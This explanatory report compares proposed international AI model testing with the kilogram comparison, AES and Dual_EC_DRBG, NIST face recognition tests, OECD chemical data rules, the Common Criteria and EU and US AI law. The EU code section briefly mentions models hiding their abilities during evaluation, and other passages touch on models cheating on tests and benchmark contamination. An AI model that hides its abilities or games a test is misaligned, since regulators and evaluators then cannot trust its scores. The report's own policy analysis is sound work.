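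### Ten laboratories and one kilogram

Until May 2019, a kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder at the BIPM. The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, so any laboratory with the right equipment can produce its own kilogram. It can use a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, or calculate the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. Both methods are difficult, and the laboratories need to know whether their kilograms agree.

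National measurement laboratories compare their measurement standards and recognize one another's calibration certificates under an arrangement signed in October 1999, which the OECD's *BIPM review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* describes. Laboratories from 38 states signed it initially. By January 2021 it covered 63 member states and 39 associates, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from the Japanese research institute AIST.

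The latest comparison of kilograms had ten participants (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, 2026). To enter, a laboratory needed a peer-reviewed paper on its experiment, a detailed list of its uncertainties and some evidence that it could repeat its results. Each laboratory measured one or two 1 kg weights with its own experiment and sent them to the BIPM, which compared them all with a reference weight.

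The American result shows how the calculation works. NIST found that one of its cylinders was 781 micrograms (µg, billionths of a kilogram) lighter than a kilogram. The BIPM measured the cylinder using the reference weight and found it 766 µg lighter, so NIST's value for its mass was 15 µg lower than the BIPM's. NIST's other cylinder gave the same difference. The participants' average, weighted toward the more precise experiments, was 10.7 µg lower than the BIPM's values, so NIST was 4.3 µg below the average.

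| Laboratory | Method | Difference from the average (µg) | 95% margin (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Kibble balance | +20.2 | ±19.8 |
| United States | Kibble balance | −4.3 | ±23.6 |
| Germany | Silicon sphere | −7.8 | ±24.1 |
| Japan | Silicon sphere | −10.7 | ±40.1 |
| China | Joule balance, a relative of the Kibble balance | −21.5 | ±57.2 |
| Switzerland | Kibble balance | −40.4 | ±107.5 |

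Canada's result may indicate a problem, even though Switzerland's is twice as far from the average. Canada's difference from the average is just outside the margin implied by its laboratory's uncertainties, while Switzerland's is well within its margin. Canada's result is still weak evidence of a fault, because if ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of falling outside their margins by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Stock and colleagues also tested all the results together by dividing each difference by its uncertainty, squaring the quotients and adding them up. The total was 5.5, within the limit of 16.9 for consistent results.

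One of China's two weights came out 195 µg away from the other, and nobody could find the reason. The Chinese laboratory agreed to withdraw it from the calculation, but the anomalous figure is still in the published table. The German laboratory found a fault in its X-ray analysis, which had underestimated the oxygen on the surface of its silicon spheres. The correction added about 14 µg to the surface layers, and the laboratory concluded that the fault had also affected its 2019 and 2021 results. The difference between Germany and Canada has fallen from 50 µg in 2021 to 28 µg now, partly because of this correction.

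The laboratories do not yet agree well enough for each to use its own kilogram, so for now they use an agreed value. Stock and Davidson (2026) explain how it was set in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*. The average of three comparisons was 14.9 µg below the mass unit that the BIPM maintains. The previous agreed value was 7 µg below that unit, and the rules limit any change to 5 µg to keep the value stable. The official value has therefore been 12 µg below the BIPM unit since 1 March 2026.

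Membership also affects whose results count. Taiwan's laboratory took part as Chinese Taipei, and its result agreed well with the others but did not count towards the average because Chinese Taipei is an associate, not a full member. The laboratory also measured only the surface of its silicon sphere and relied on Germany for the volume and the other properties it needed. This resembles Kenya's position in the joint testing exercises, except that here the report states exactly which parts of the work others did.

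Most of this system is public. BIPM's *CIPM MRA* (2018) explains that the results of comparisons are openly available, while laboratories use a restricted website to review one another's claims about what they can measure. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016), a review by the BIPM's supervisory committee, counted almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 such claims, and acknowledged that the work took significant resources.

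The Network could copy the table's format without waiting for better science, by listing each institute's name, result and uncertainty. The July 2025 report combined the institutes' hacking results, so outsiders can't tell whether any institute was in Canada's position or China's.

### Samples with known properties

Most laboratories check their equipment with a *certified reference material* rather than by taking part in a comparison of kilograms. This is a sample whose certificate states some of its properties and how uncertain those figures are. NIST sells hundreds of them, including peanut butter. A food laboratory measures the fat in the peanut butter and compares its result with the certificate. If the two disagree by more than the uncertainties allow, the laboratory has to find out what is wrong before it tests other food.

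The peanut butter's certificate is public, which does no harm because publishing the fat content doesn't change it. AI test items seem to differ, since publishing them can put the answers into the training data of later models. A model that has finished training can't learn the answers, so the closest equivalent of the peanut butter would be a fixed open-weight model with published scores rather than a fixed set of questions.

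Suppose several institutes ran the weaker of July's two models on the 79 Intercode tasks and agreed that it solves about 57% of them, with a margin of four points. A new institute could run the same model on the same tasks before testing a model of unknown ability. If it got 40%, it would know that its own set-up had a fault, perhaps a blocked network connection or a missing file. The institutes would have to cut off the model's access to published solutions and adopt new reference models from time to time. A set-up that works for a weak model may still limit a strong one that needs more tokens.

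### How far AI testing resembles measurement

The Network's guidance recommends practices that are standard in physics, such as repeating runs and stating uncertainties. These are easy to apply to AI evaluation, but the idea of a unit of measurement is harder to apply.

The American Kibble balance and the Japanese silicon sphere are physically very different, yet their kilograms differed by only about 6 µg. By contrast, the two hacking benchmarks in the July 2025 exercise gave the same model very different scores. The percentage of tasks a model solves depends on which tasks are included, and there is no common definition of hacking ability for both benchmarks to measure.

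Measuring AI performance with a benchmark is more like measuring hardness than mass. In a Rockwell test, an engineer presses a point into a piece of metal under a set load and measures how deep it goes. The procedure defines the quantity, so a different point or load gives a different scale, and there is no exact conversion between scales. Laboratories can still compare their results because they follow the same detailed procedure and check their machines on metal blocks of certified hardness. Institutes can share an AI benchmark in the same way if they fix the agent, the tools, the token limit and the scoring as strictly as engineers fix the point and the load.

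The comparison is limited, though, because engineers know from long experience how a steel gear of a given hardness will wear, whereas nobody has comparable experience of what happens in the world when a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking puzzles. Institutes could therefore agree perfectly on a score and still not know what it means in practice.

The institutes would also have to work much faster than metrologists do. Some laboratories began measuring for the kilogram comparison in September 2024, and the final report is dated December 2025. Most of the weights changed by less than 5 µg over the comparison, whereas an AI company may replace its best model twice in that time. A comparison on this schedule would therefore provide a good deal of information about the testers but very little about current models. It would still be useful if the institutes ran it to check themselves and used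 quicker tests to check the models.

### A cipher chosen in public

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to design a replacement for the ageing American encryption standard. Fifteen designs met the entry rules. Their inventors and anyone else interested then tried to break them, published the attacks and argued about them at open conferences. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001 and is now used almost everywhere.

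The competition gave foreign governments unusually good reasons to trust an American standard. The designers were not American, the losing teams had a strong incentive to find flaws in the winner, and NIST published its reasons. The institutes could run a similar contest for evaluation methods, in which teams would submit tests and try to show how a model could cheat on rival teams' tests.

AES also shows how a fully public tool can protect a secret. Cryptographers assume that an enemy knows everything about the cipher except the *key*, a random number of at least 128 bits that each user chooses. Many people favour a similar compromise for AI testing, in which the evaluation framework is public and a set of test items is private. But test items are harder to replace than keys. If a key leaks, the user can generate another in a fraction of a second, whereas an institute whose biology questions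 leak has to pay experts to write new ones and then check that they are equally hard.

### Test vectors and what they can't catch

A programmer who writes an AES program needs to know whether it is correct. NIST therefore publishes *test vectors*, which are known inputs with the correct outputs. One of the examples in the AES standard looks like this:

```
key:     000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f
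input:   00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff
output:  69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a
```

Changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, so a faulty program is very unlikely to get the right answer by luck. But a developer could cheat by storing the published answers in the program, so for official validation NIST generates new inputs and works out the answers with a program it already trusts.

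NIST and Canada's signals intelligence agency have run a joint programme to validate encryption products since 1995. A company that wants to sell such a product to either government pays an independent accredited laboratory to test it. The laboratory reports to the two governments, which review the work and issue a certificate. The company's source code stays confidential, while the standard, the example test vectors and the list of certificates are public.

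Test vectors would work well for one part of AI testing, the scorer. An institute could publish 200 finished answers with the scores that human experts agreed on, and every new version of a scoring program would have to reproduce those scores. A few such examples would probably have exposed the faulty multiple-choice scorer. The examples could include a German answer containing "Straße" and a reply that leaks a password while refusing to reveal it. A judge model might eventually learn the published examples, so the institute would need to keep some private.

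They would not work for the model itself. NIST can produce as many new AES inputs as it likes because a computer can calculate the correct output for each one. A computer can do the same for arithmetic problems, but no program can reliably answer new questions about making a toxin. A correct AES program also always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

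Validation also covers less than buyers might assume. A certificate applies to particular versions of a product, which suits encryption hardware better than a model that its developer updates every few weeks. In a bulletin on random number generators, NIST (2015) says that laboratories cannot check some requirements, and leaves those to whoever builds or installs the software. NIST also reports there that the programme stopped testing a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in 2014. Until then, laboratories had checked that companies implemented it correctly.

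### A standard with a suspected back door

Encryption needs random numbers that nobody else can predict. NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG as one of the methods for producing them. It uses an *elliptic curve*, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. If *P* is a point and *s* is a whole number, *sP* means *P* added to itself *s* times. With a suitable curve, it is practically impossible to work out *s* from *P* and *sP*.

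The standard gave two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

```
output = x-coordinate of sQ, without its first 16 bits
new s  = x-coordinate of sP
```

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which takes a computer very little time. One of them gives the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

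*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

and the x-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number. From then on the attacker can predict everything the generator produces, including the keys that protect other people's messages. Somebody who doesn't know *d* sees nothing unusual.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had chosen the points dishonestly. NIST left the method in the standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had supplied the points, and companies had to use them to get a validation certificate.

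The drafting had been far less open than the AES competition. NIST's John Kelsey recalls in his slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the work began around 1998 in a committee for banking standards, whose documents the public could not see, which made it hard to get comments from academics. The project made little progress, and eventually NIST and NSA staff did most of the work, with some help from the Canadians.

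In September 2013, news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks suggested that the NSA had planted a back door in the generator, though nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *d*. NIST (2013) told users to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment. About 70 government vendors were still using it then, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). According to Threatpost, the generator was at the core of a secret $10 million contract between the NSA and the security company RSA. NIST removed the generator from the draft standard in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the loss of public confidence.

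The design proved dangerous even apart from the NSA. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that intruders had altered the software in some of its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced *Q* with a point of their own, taking over what was suspected to be someone else's back door.

NIST asked outside cryptographers to review what had happened. They advised it to hire more cryptographers and not to defer to the NSA. In 2016 NIST published a formal account of how it develops cryptographic standards, committing to openness and public comment. It had already reopened the random number standard for public comment. NIST lists two further rounds in 2014 and has published the comments it received. It later held another open contest, for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and published the first resulting standards in 2024.

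Every validated copy of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG had passed its test vectors, which check only whether a program follows the standard. Similarly, if the institutes all reproduced the same score on the same benchmark, that would show that they had followed the procedure, but not that the procedure was good.

Publishing the whole method had not been enough either. Anyone could read the standard, and two outsiders did find the weakness, but outsiders could not see where *P* and *Q* had come from. Shared AI tests also have such constants, such as the cutoff between a B and a C in Moonshot or the score at which an institute calls a model dangerous. Whoever sets these numbers should also publish how they were derived. This is especially important for the American centre, which sits inside NIST and has orders to promote American dominance as well as to measure models. Foreign governments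 may want to see the derivation even if they don't suspect a trick.

A bad AI evaluation produces bad scores, but it is easier to replace than a bad cipher, which can be built into banks' hardware.

### Face recognition on photographs nobody else sees

NIST's face recognition tests are probably the closest model for a shared test with private questions. Developers anywhere can enter for free. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes the usual steps for one of the tests. The developer signs an agreement, writes software to fit a published interface, runs it through a validation package and sends it to NIST. NIST then runs the software on photographs that it keeps in-house. For its main set of tests in 2019, it used 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST publishes the accuracy results under the developer's name but does not examine how the software works.

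The tests have grown quickly. In 2018, NIST reported on 127 algorithms from 45 developers in its test of searching for one face among many. By 2022, its separate test of whether two photographs show the same person had covered 814 algorithms from 296 developers, according to *What is the FRVT* in the trade publication Biometric Update. Neurotechnology, which sells such software, has since counted 451 developers in NIST's summary table. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* lists companies from Vietnam and India among recent entrants. Chinese developers also take part.

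Buyers use NIST's results, although NIST does not certify the software or tell anyone what to buy. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* reports that a NIST evaluation is expected for many public and private contracts and required for some. In Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, a supplier of fingerprint software says that customers consult NIST's fingerprint tests when they choose systems for passports and elections. Companies also advertise their rankings, as Idemia did in August 2026 after coming first in most categories of the search test, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).

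Some of NIST's rules would suit AI tests with very little change. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) limits developers to one submission every four months in the main tests, which makes it much harder to submit 20 variants and advertise the one that scored best by chance. NIST also publishes the interface, so developers know exactly how it will run their software, but not which data it will use.

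NIST also publishes error rates for face recognition software but leaves each border agency to choose its own match threshold. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the threshold is the lowest score that counts as a match. A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but rejects more genuine travellers. Safety institutes could similarly publish how often a model succeeds with different numbers of attempts and token budgets, and leave each government to decide what success rate is too high.

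A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, gives results for one algorithm at a single threshold, set to mistake one person for another about once in 33,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm wrongly matched roughly one pair in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland, one in 2,700 when both were born in Kenya and one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. A Kenyan official who saw only the overall figure would badly underestimate the risk of false matches. NIST could measure these differences because it has photographs of people from all these countries, which is an argument for including Kiswahili and Telugu in AI tests even when most of the users speak English.

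As the best algorithms improved, their measured errors stopped falling. The causes Grother gives include twins and mislabelled photographs in the private data. When the same person appears under two identities, a correct match counts as a mistake. Developers can't find these labelling errors because they can't see the photographs, but they can sometimes catch other mistakes. In 2020 Trueface said it had repeatedly told NIST that the published speeds of its software didn't match its own measurements on similar equipment. The figures later improved without a new submission, according to Biometric Update's *Trueface jumps into top ten in genuine face biometric template matching time*, though NIST never confirmed that the complaints were the reason.

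Hundreds of developers also depend on a single agency's computers. In August 2025, NIST's face and iris tests were on hold for a system upgrade (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*), and no other body had the photographs needed to run them.

Good results on one kind of photograph don't reliably predict results on another. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* found that 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate when comparing a posed photograph with a visa photograph. None were that accurate when comparing an unposed photograph with one from a kiosk. Face recognition tests at least have right answers, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. But experts can disagree about whether a model failed a safety test if it gave a warning and then some of the harmful advice it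 was asked for.

Face recognition also changes slowly enough for test results to stay useful. ROC, another vendor, used NIST's data to compare algorithms on visa and border photographs. It reported that the ten best from the past three years made about a third fewer errors than the ten best older ones. A passport office that relies on last year's ranking will seldom choose a much worse algorithm, but last year's result for an AI model may describe a product that its developer no longer sells.

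The main obstacle to copying NIST's system is that developers have to hand over their software. Face recognition companies do this because their software is small, NIST promises to protect their intellectual property, and their customers want to see a result. AI companies have more to lose from a leak, their largest models need far more hardware to run, and they already sell many subscriptions without a government score. If governments and large companies bought only models that an institute had tested on private questions, AI developers would have the same reason to cooperate that face recognition companies have.

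## When one country accepts another's test results

Buyers in many countries consult NIST's face recognition results, but no foreign government has to accept them. Under *mutual recognition*, a country agrees to accept another's test results or certificates without repeating the tests. Governments have done this with chemical safety data since 1981 and, less smoothly, with secure computer products since the late 1990s. In both cases they needed much more than a common test method.

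### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to show governments how the pesticide affects people and wildlife. Testing one new active ingredient costs about €21.5 million, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, and a government needs almost two person-years to review the data. If Japan, Germany and Brazil all required slightly different tests, the company would have to repeat much of the testing, and laboratories would use more animals.

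The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, avoids this through a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), which has four parts:

- *Test guidelines* fix the procedure for each test. In the one for acute poisoning in fish, for example, the laboratory exposes the fish for 96 hours and counts the deaths.
- *Good Laboratory Practice* (GLP) is a set of rules on how a laboratory plans, runs, records and archives its studies, so that somebody else can check them later.
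- Each government inspects its own laboratories. Every ten years, a team of inspectors from other countries evaluates how well it does so.
- Under a binding OECD decision of 1981, members must accept data from any other member that followed the guidelines and GLP.

A regulator with good reason to doubt a laboratory can ask that laboratory's government about its record. If a country rejects a valid study, companies can report that country to the OECD's staff. They can also report differences in how countries apply GLP, and a working party then suggests a solution. The OECD relies mostly on peer pressure to make its members comply.

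Each country must accept the data but can decide for itself what to do about them. Germany could ban a pesticide that Japan allows, even if both had read the same fish study.

Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join in stages by adopting the same test methods and quality rules. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand are now full participants. China, a major chemicals producer, is not. Members have to accept data from a qualified laboratory in India as they do from one in Germany. Installing Inspect doesn't give a country a similar right to have its test results accepted elsewhere.

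### What the savings depend on

The OECD estimates that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs. About two-thirds of the savings come from pesticides, and OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* gives the calculation. Suppose companies launch *N* new pesticides a year in *k* regions, and testing costs *C* for each. Without common rules, every region after the first would reject a share *r* of the data, and companies would have to repeat those tests. MAD therefore saves

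*NC*(*k* − 1)*r*.

With the OECD's figures of 11 pesticides, €21.5 million, 3.5 regions and 35%, this comes to about €207 million.

The 35% figure is the weakest. The OECD derived it from a survey of pesticide companies, which benefit from the system and had to imagine what would happen without it. The OECD considers the figure conservative because it assumes countries would still accept nearly two-thirds of the data from tests that didn't follow their own methods. If only 10% of the data would be rejected, the saving on pesticides would be about €59 million. The OECD's cost figure of €8.4 million covers only its own staff and the work of taking part in meetings, not the national inspectors. Still, MAD's savings on pesticides alone would cover that €8.4 million if regions would otherwise have rejected just 1.4% of the data.

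AI companies would probably save less money from mutual recognition than chemical companies do, because running an existing benchmark costs far less than testing a pesticide. They might care more about saving time. Chemical companies told the OECD that avoiding delays could be worth about as much as avoiding repeat tests, and an AI model may be out of date within a few months.

### Security products: a promise that had to shrink

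The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor describes what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory checks those claims, and a government body issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), just over 30 countries accept one another's certificates. Some also issue certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus joined the second group in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Only accepting certificates might suit a country that wants reliable AI test results but can't afford a large institute, though it would depend on other countries' laboratories.

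Certificates traditionally carry an *evaluation assurance level*, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1 the laboratory mostly checks that the product works as its documents describe. At EAL7 the developer also has to supply a mathematical proof about the design. The level reflects how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's claims. Vendors could choose modest claims, so a buyer comparing two firewalls certified at EAL4 could not tell from the level alone which was safer.

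Members originally recognised certificates up to EAL4. In September 2012, they agreed in Paris on a different approach, announced in the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). Government agencies, vendors and laboratories would together write a *collaborative protection profile* for each type of product, a detailed list of security requirements and how to test them. The members wanted to make ordinary commercial products more secure without making them much more expensive or much slower to reach the market. They also wanted results that were, in the statement's words, "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective".

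The new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, members fully recognise certificates based on a collaborative profile. They recognise other certificates only up to EAL2, plus a check on how the vendor fixes flaws. Two countries, which the committee did not name, had objected to the EAL2 limit.

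The members narrowed their promise because they could not be sure that laboratories in different countries would reach the same result at the higher levels, where more depends on the evaluator's skill. In AI testing, a hacking benchmark with fixed tasks, tools and token limits resembles a collaborative profile. A week of expert red teaming is more like a high assurance level, because it may find more but another team could easily find different problems. Countries that want to recognise each other's AI results could reasonably begin with fixed benchmarks.

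### What AI testing still lacks

| | Chemicals | Security products | AI models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to test | Many governments require data before a product is sold | Government buyers ask for certificates | EU law, but mostly voluntary testing elsewhere |
| Common method | Detailed test guidelines | Common Criteria and protection profiles | General advice, some of it in draft |
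| Competent laboratories | GLP | Licensed laboratories | No common qualification |
| Inspection | National inspectors, whom foreign inspectors evaluate | Members assess one another's certification bodies | No international system |
| Duty to accept results | Legally binding | A commitment without legal force | None |
| Disputes | OECD staff and a working party | Discussion in a committee | No formal procedure |

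Common Criteria members accept each other's results without a legal duty to do so, and AI institutes might too, but doing so without inspection would be harder. A regulator in Seoul who receives a score from an unfamiliar foreign laboratory needs some reason to think that its staff set up the sandbox correctly and reported every run. The evaluation log helps, much as GLP's archived records do, but somebody has to check that the log is complete. AI testing laboratories could also seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competent testing, as laboratories in many fields already do.

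Companies' reasons for testing may matter most. The OECD lists strong industry support among the causes of MAD's success, and companies supported it because several governments were about to demand the same expensive data. AI companies have so far faced few duplicate legal requirements, so they have little reason to lobby for mutual recognition. That could change quickly if more countries make testing compulsory.

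The OECD's members also settled on a common method before each country became attached to its own. They adopted MAD in 1981, agreed the next year that governments should have safety data before new chemicals went on sale, and then began setting up national notification systems. Governments now writing AI laws have a similar opportunity.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The nearest American equivalent of an OECD test guideline is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmarks on language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 and said the agency wanted to encourage voluntary adoption. The Network was still citing the first public draft when it published its own guidance in July.

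The Network's document has no legal force either. The UK AI Security Institute expects further guidance, especially on agents, and wants continued coordination with standards bodies, which could eventually turn some of this advice into formal standards.

Unlike the fish guideline, neither document sets a fixed procedure. Two evaluators could follow all the advice and still test the same model with different benchmarks, prompts and token limits. This flexibility is deliberate, since a test that suits a bank's chatbot may be useless for judging cyber risk. But a regulator can't assume that two results are comparable just because both evaluators followed the guidance.

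Another NIST draft moves further away from common tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) A hospital choosing software could find this very useful, but another hospital couldn't simply reuse the resulting score.

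NIST's new platform for testing models on private data is more standardised because NIST supplies the test data. Taking part is voluntary, and the first phase accepts only a few outside models. NIST has warned users against reading too much into early results, which cover only a few datasets and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC work more slowly. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. Auditors can certify a company against it, but it doesn't specify how to measure whether a model can hack. ISO and IEC are also developing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119.

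The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission formally references one of them, a company that follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise. A test method included in such a standard could therefore gain legal weight. But the European work has concentrated on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, while the safety institutes mostly test general-purpose models.

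### What European law requires

For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the code's chairs call it "a voluntary tool" for complying with the AI Act. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their legal duties, and the rest must do so another way.

The code's safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, which the law treats as posing "systemic risk". Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that one appendix requires elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do and keeps models from hiding their abilities. The International Network for Advanced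 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that evaluations must also have internal and external validity, meaning that the test is sound and its results hold in the real world.

These goals are demanding, but they don't specify a procedure. A laboratory can check whether it exposed the fish for 96 hours, but whether an AI evaluation used state-of-the-art elicitation is a matter of opinion, and the answer may change within months.

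The code also requires tests by independent evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions. A developer can skip these tests if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. Like mutual recognition, the second exception avoids repeating a test, but it carries results over between models instead of countries. Whether two models are similar depends partly on their benchmark scores, so contamination could have legal consequences. If the older model's scores are inflated, a more capable new model could look no more dangerous than the old one.

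The EU also has not settled who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission invited experts to a workshop to help its AI Office develop requirements for evaluators' skills and independence. Other governments would need to know those requirements before they could trust a European evaluator's results, and the EU would need to know theirs.

Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to *Article 92*, the European Commission's page on that part of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's information isn't enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to help, and a developer that refuses access can be fined. The detailed rules came into force on 10 August, according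 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that a draft of those rules let the Commission demand a model's source code and weights as well as API access.

The AI Office can therefore repeat a test itself, whatever another country's institute has found. It can consider a British result as evidence, but the result has no special legal status.

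California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before the bill passed. Developers in California can choose their own tests, and the law doesn't require any other state or country to accept the results.

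### Agreements between institutes

The institutes have signed several bilateral agreements, which are more about working together than accepting each other's results. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to develop tests together and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Australia and Canada signed a memorandum in March 2026, and Britain and Australia signed another on 25 May.

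The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: sharing information and testing methods, joint research, and support for the Network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds possible staff exchanges. Neither mentions a promise to accept the other country's test results. Such a promise would have been premature, because Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. Staff exchanges might make it easier to agree on one later.

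Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in 2026 that covers best practice, research and exchanges of expertise. Germany's digital minister said that the cooperation respected the powers of the EU's AI Office, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. Because of those powers, Germany could not promise that the AI Office would accept a British test as proof that a general-purpose model complied with European law, even if Germany trusted the test completely.

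Germany decided to create an institute only on 8 June 2026, and deliberately gave it no regulatory role. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) explain that developers may be more willing to give confidential access to a scientific partner than to a regulator. They see a risk in the temporary arrangement, under which two agencies with enforcement powers run the institute. A developer might fear that one of them would use what it learned to ask the Commission to act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could give those agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer.

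This advice would protect the institute's access but make mutual recognition harder. A regulator can't accept a test result if the institute won't say which model it tested. And if the institute's results automatically had legal consequences in ten countries, developers might stop volunteering their unreleased models.

The older systems avoid this problem because governments seldom run the tests themselves. A chemical company pays a laboratory that the government inspects, and the company has to submit the data before it can sell its product. Mutual recognition in AI may develop the same way, through outside evaluators that developers hire to meet their legal duties. The safety institutes could then write test methods and check the evaluators' work, while keeping their own confidential tests separate.

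### "Test once, share results"

Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data and evaluations, tried to create such a system in February 2025, when it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to develop new tests. Scale would run the tests for developers of any size, who could have each model tested once and choose whether to share the results with safety institutes in several countries. The company argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing infrastructure.

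The plan included a common method and a laboratory, but the announcement did not require other institutes to accept the results. Developers could also choose whether to share them, so a company with a bad score could keep it private. Scale mentioned tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding. These are useful for comparing products, but a government worried about weapons would still need other tests.

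By the end of June the institute had a new name and new priorities, and Meta had bought 49% of Scale. Meta develops its own AI models, so a rival or a foreign government could reasonably doubt Scale's independence as a tester. The OECD and Common Criteria systems have inspectors and licensing bodies to deal with such doubts, while Scale had only its agreement with one institute.

The partnership survived, and its first published benchmark was DualChem, the set of chemistry questions that partly relies on withheld data. DualChem gives the American government a test in an area it cares about. The international part of the plan is much less visible, and no other institute is known to have agreed to use Scale's results instead of its own.

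### Does it matter which tool produced the result?

No regulator is known to accept a result because it came from Inspect or Moonshot. The AI Act doesn't name either tool. The Network mentions both as examples of useful software, but that doesn't mean it approves every use of them.

It would be strange for a regulator to accept a result just because the tester used Inspect. An inspector checks that a toxicology laboratory has maintained its scales properly, but would never approve a study just because of their brand. A tester can use the latest version of Inspect and still choose a contaminated benchmark, a poor judge model or a token limit that is far too low.

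The tools can still make a result easier to accept, because a regulator who receives an Inspect log can read the conversations and rerun some of the tasks. A regulator could also specify what a log must contain without requiring a particular program, so developers could use Moonshot or OpenCompass if they recorded the same information.

Writing a particular tool into law would cause problems of its own. Inspect changes so often that legislators could not review each release. If they approved a single version, testers might have to keep using it even after a later release fixed a serious bug. Requiring Inspect by law would also give the British government and Meridian Labs considerable influence over other countries' regulation.

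### Different countries, different harms

Governments also disagree about which harms matter. The EU's code singles out four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch policy organisation ALLAI, adds that the code's wider definition of risk includes harm to fundamental rights and democratic processes. The American centre puts cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons first. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) includes a plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's risk framework. A European official could fairly ask why the EU should rely on tests chosen by a government with different priorities.

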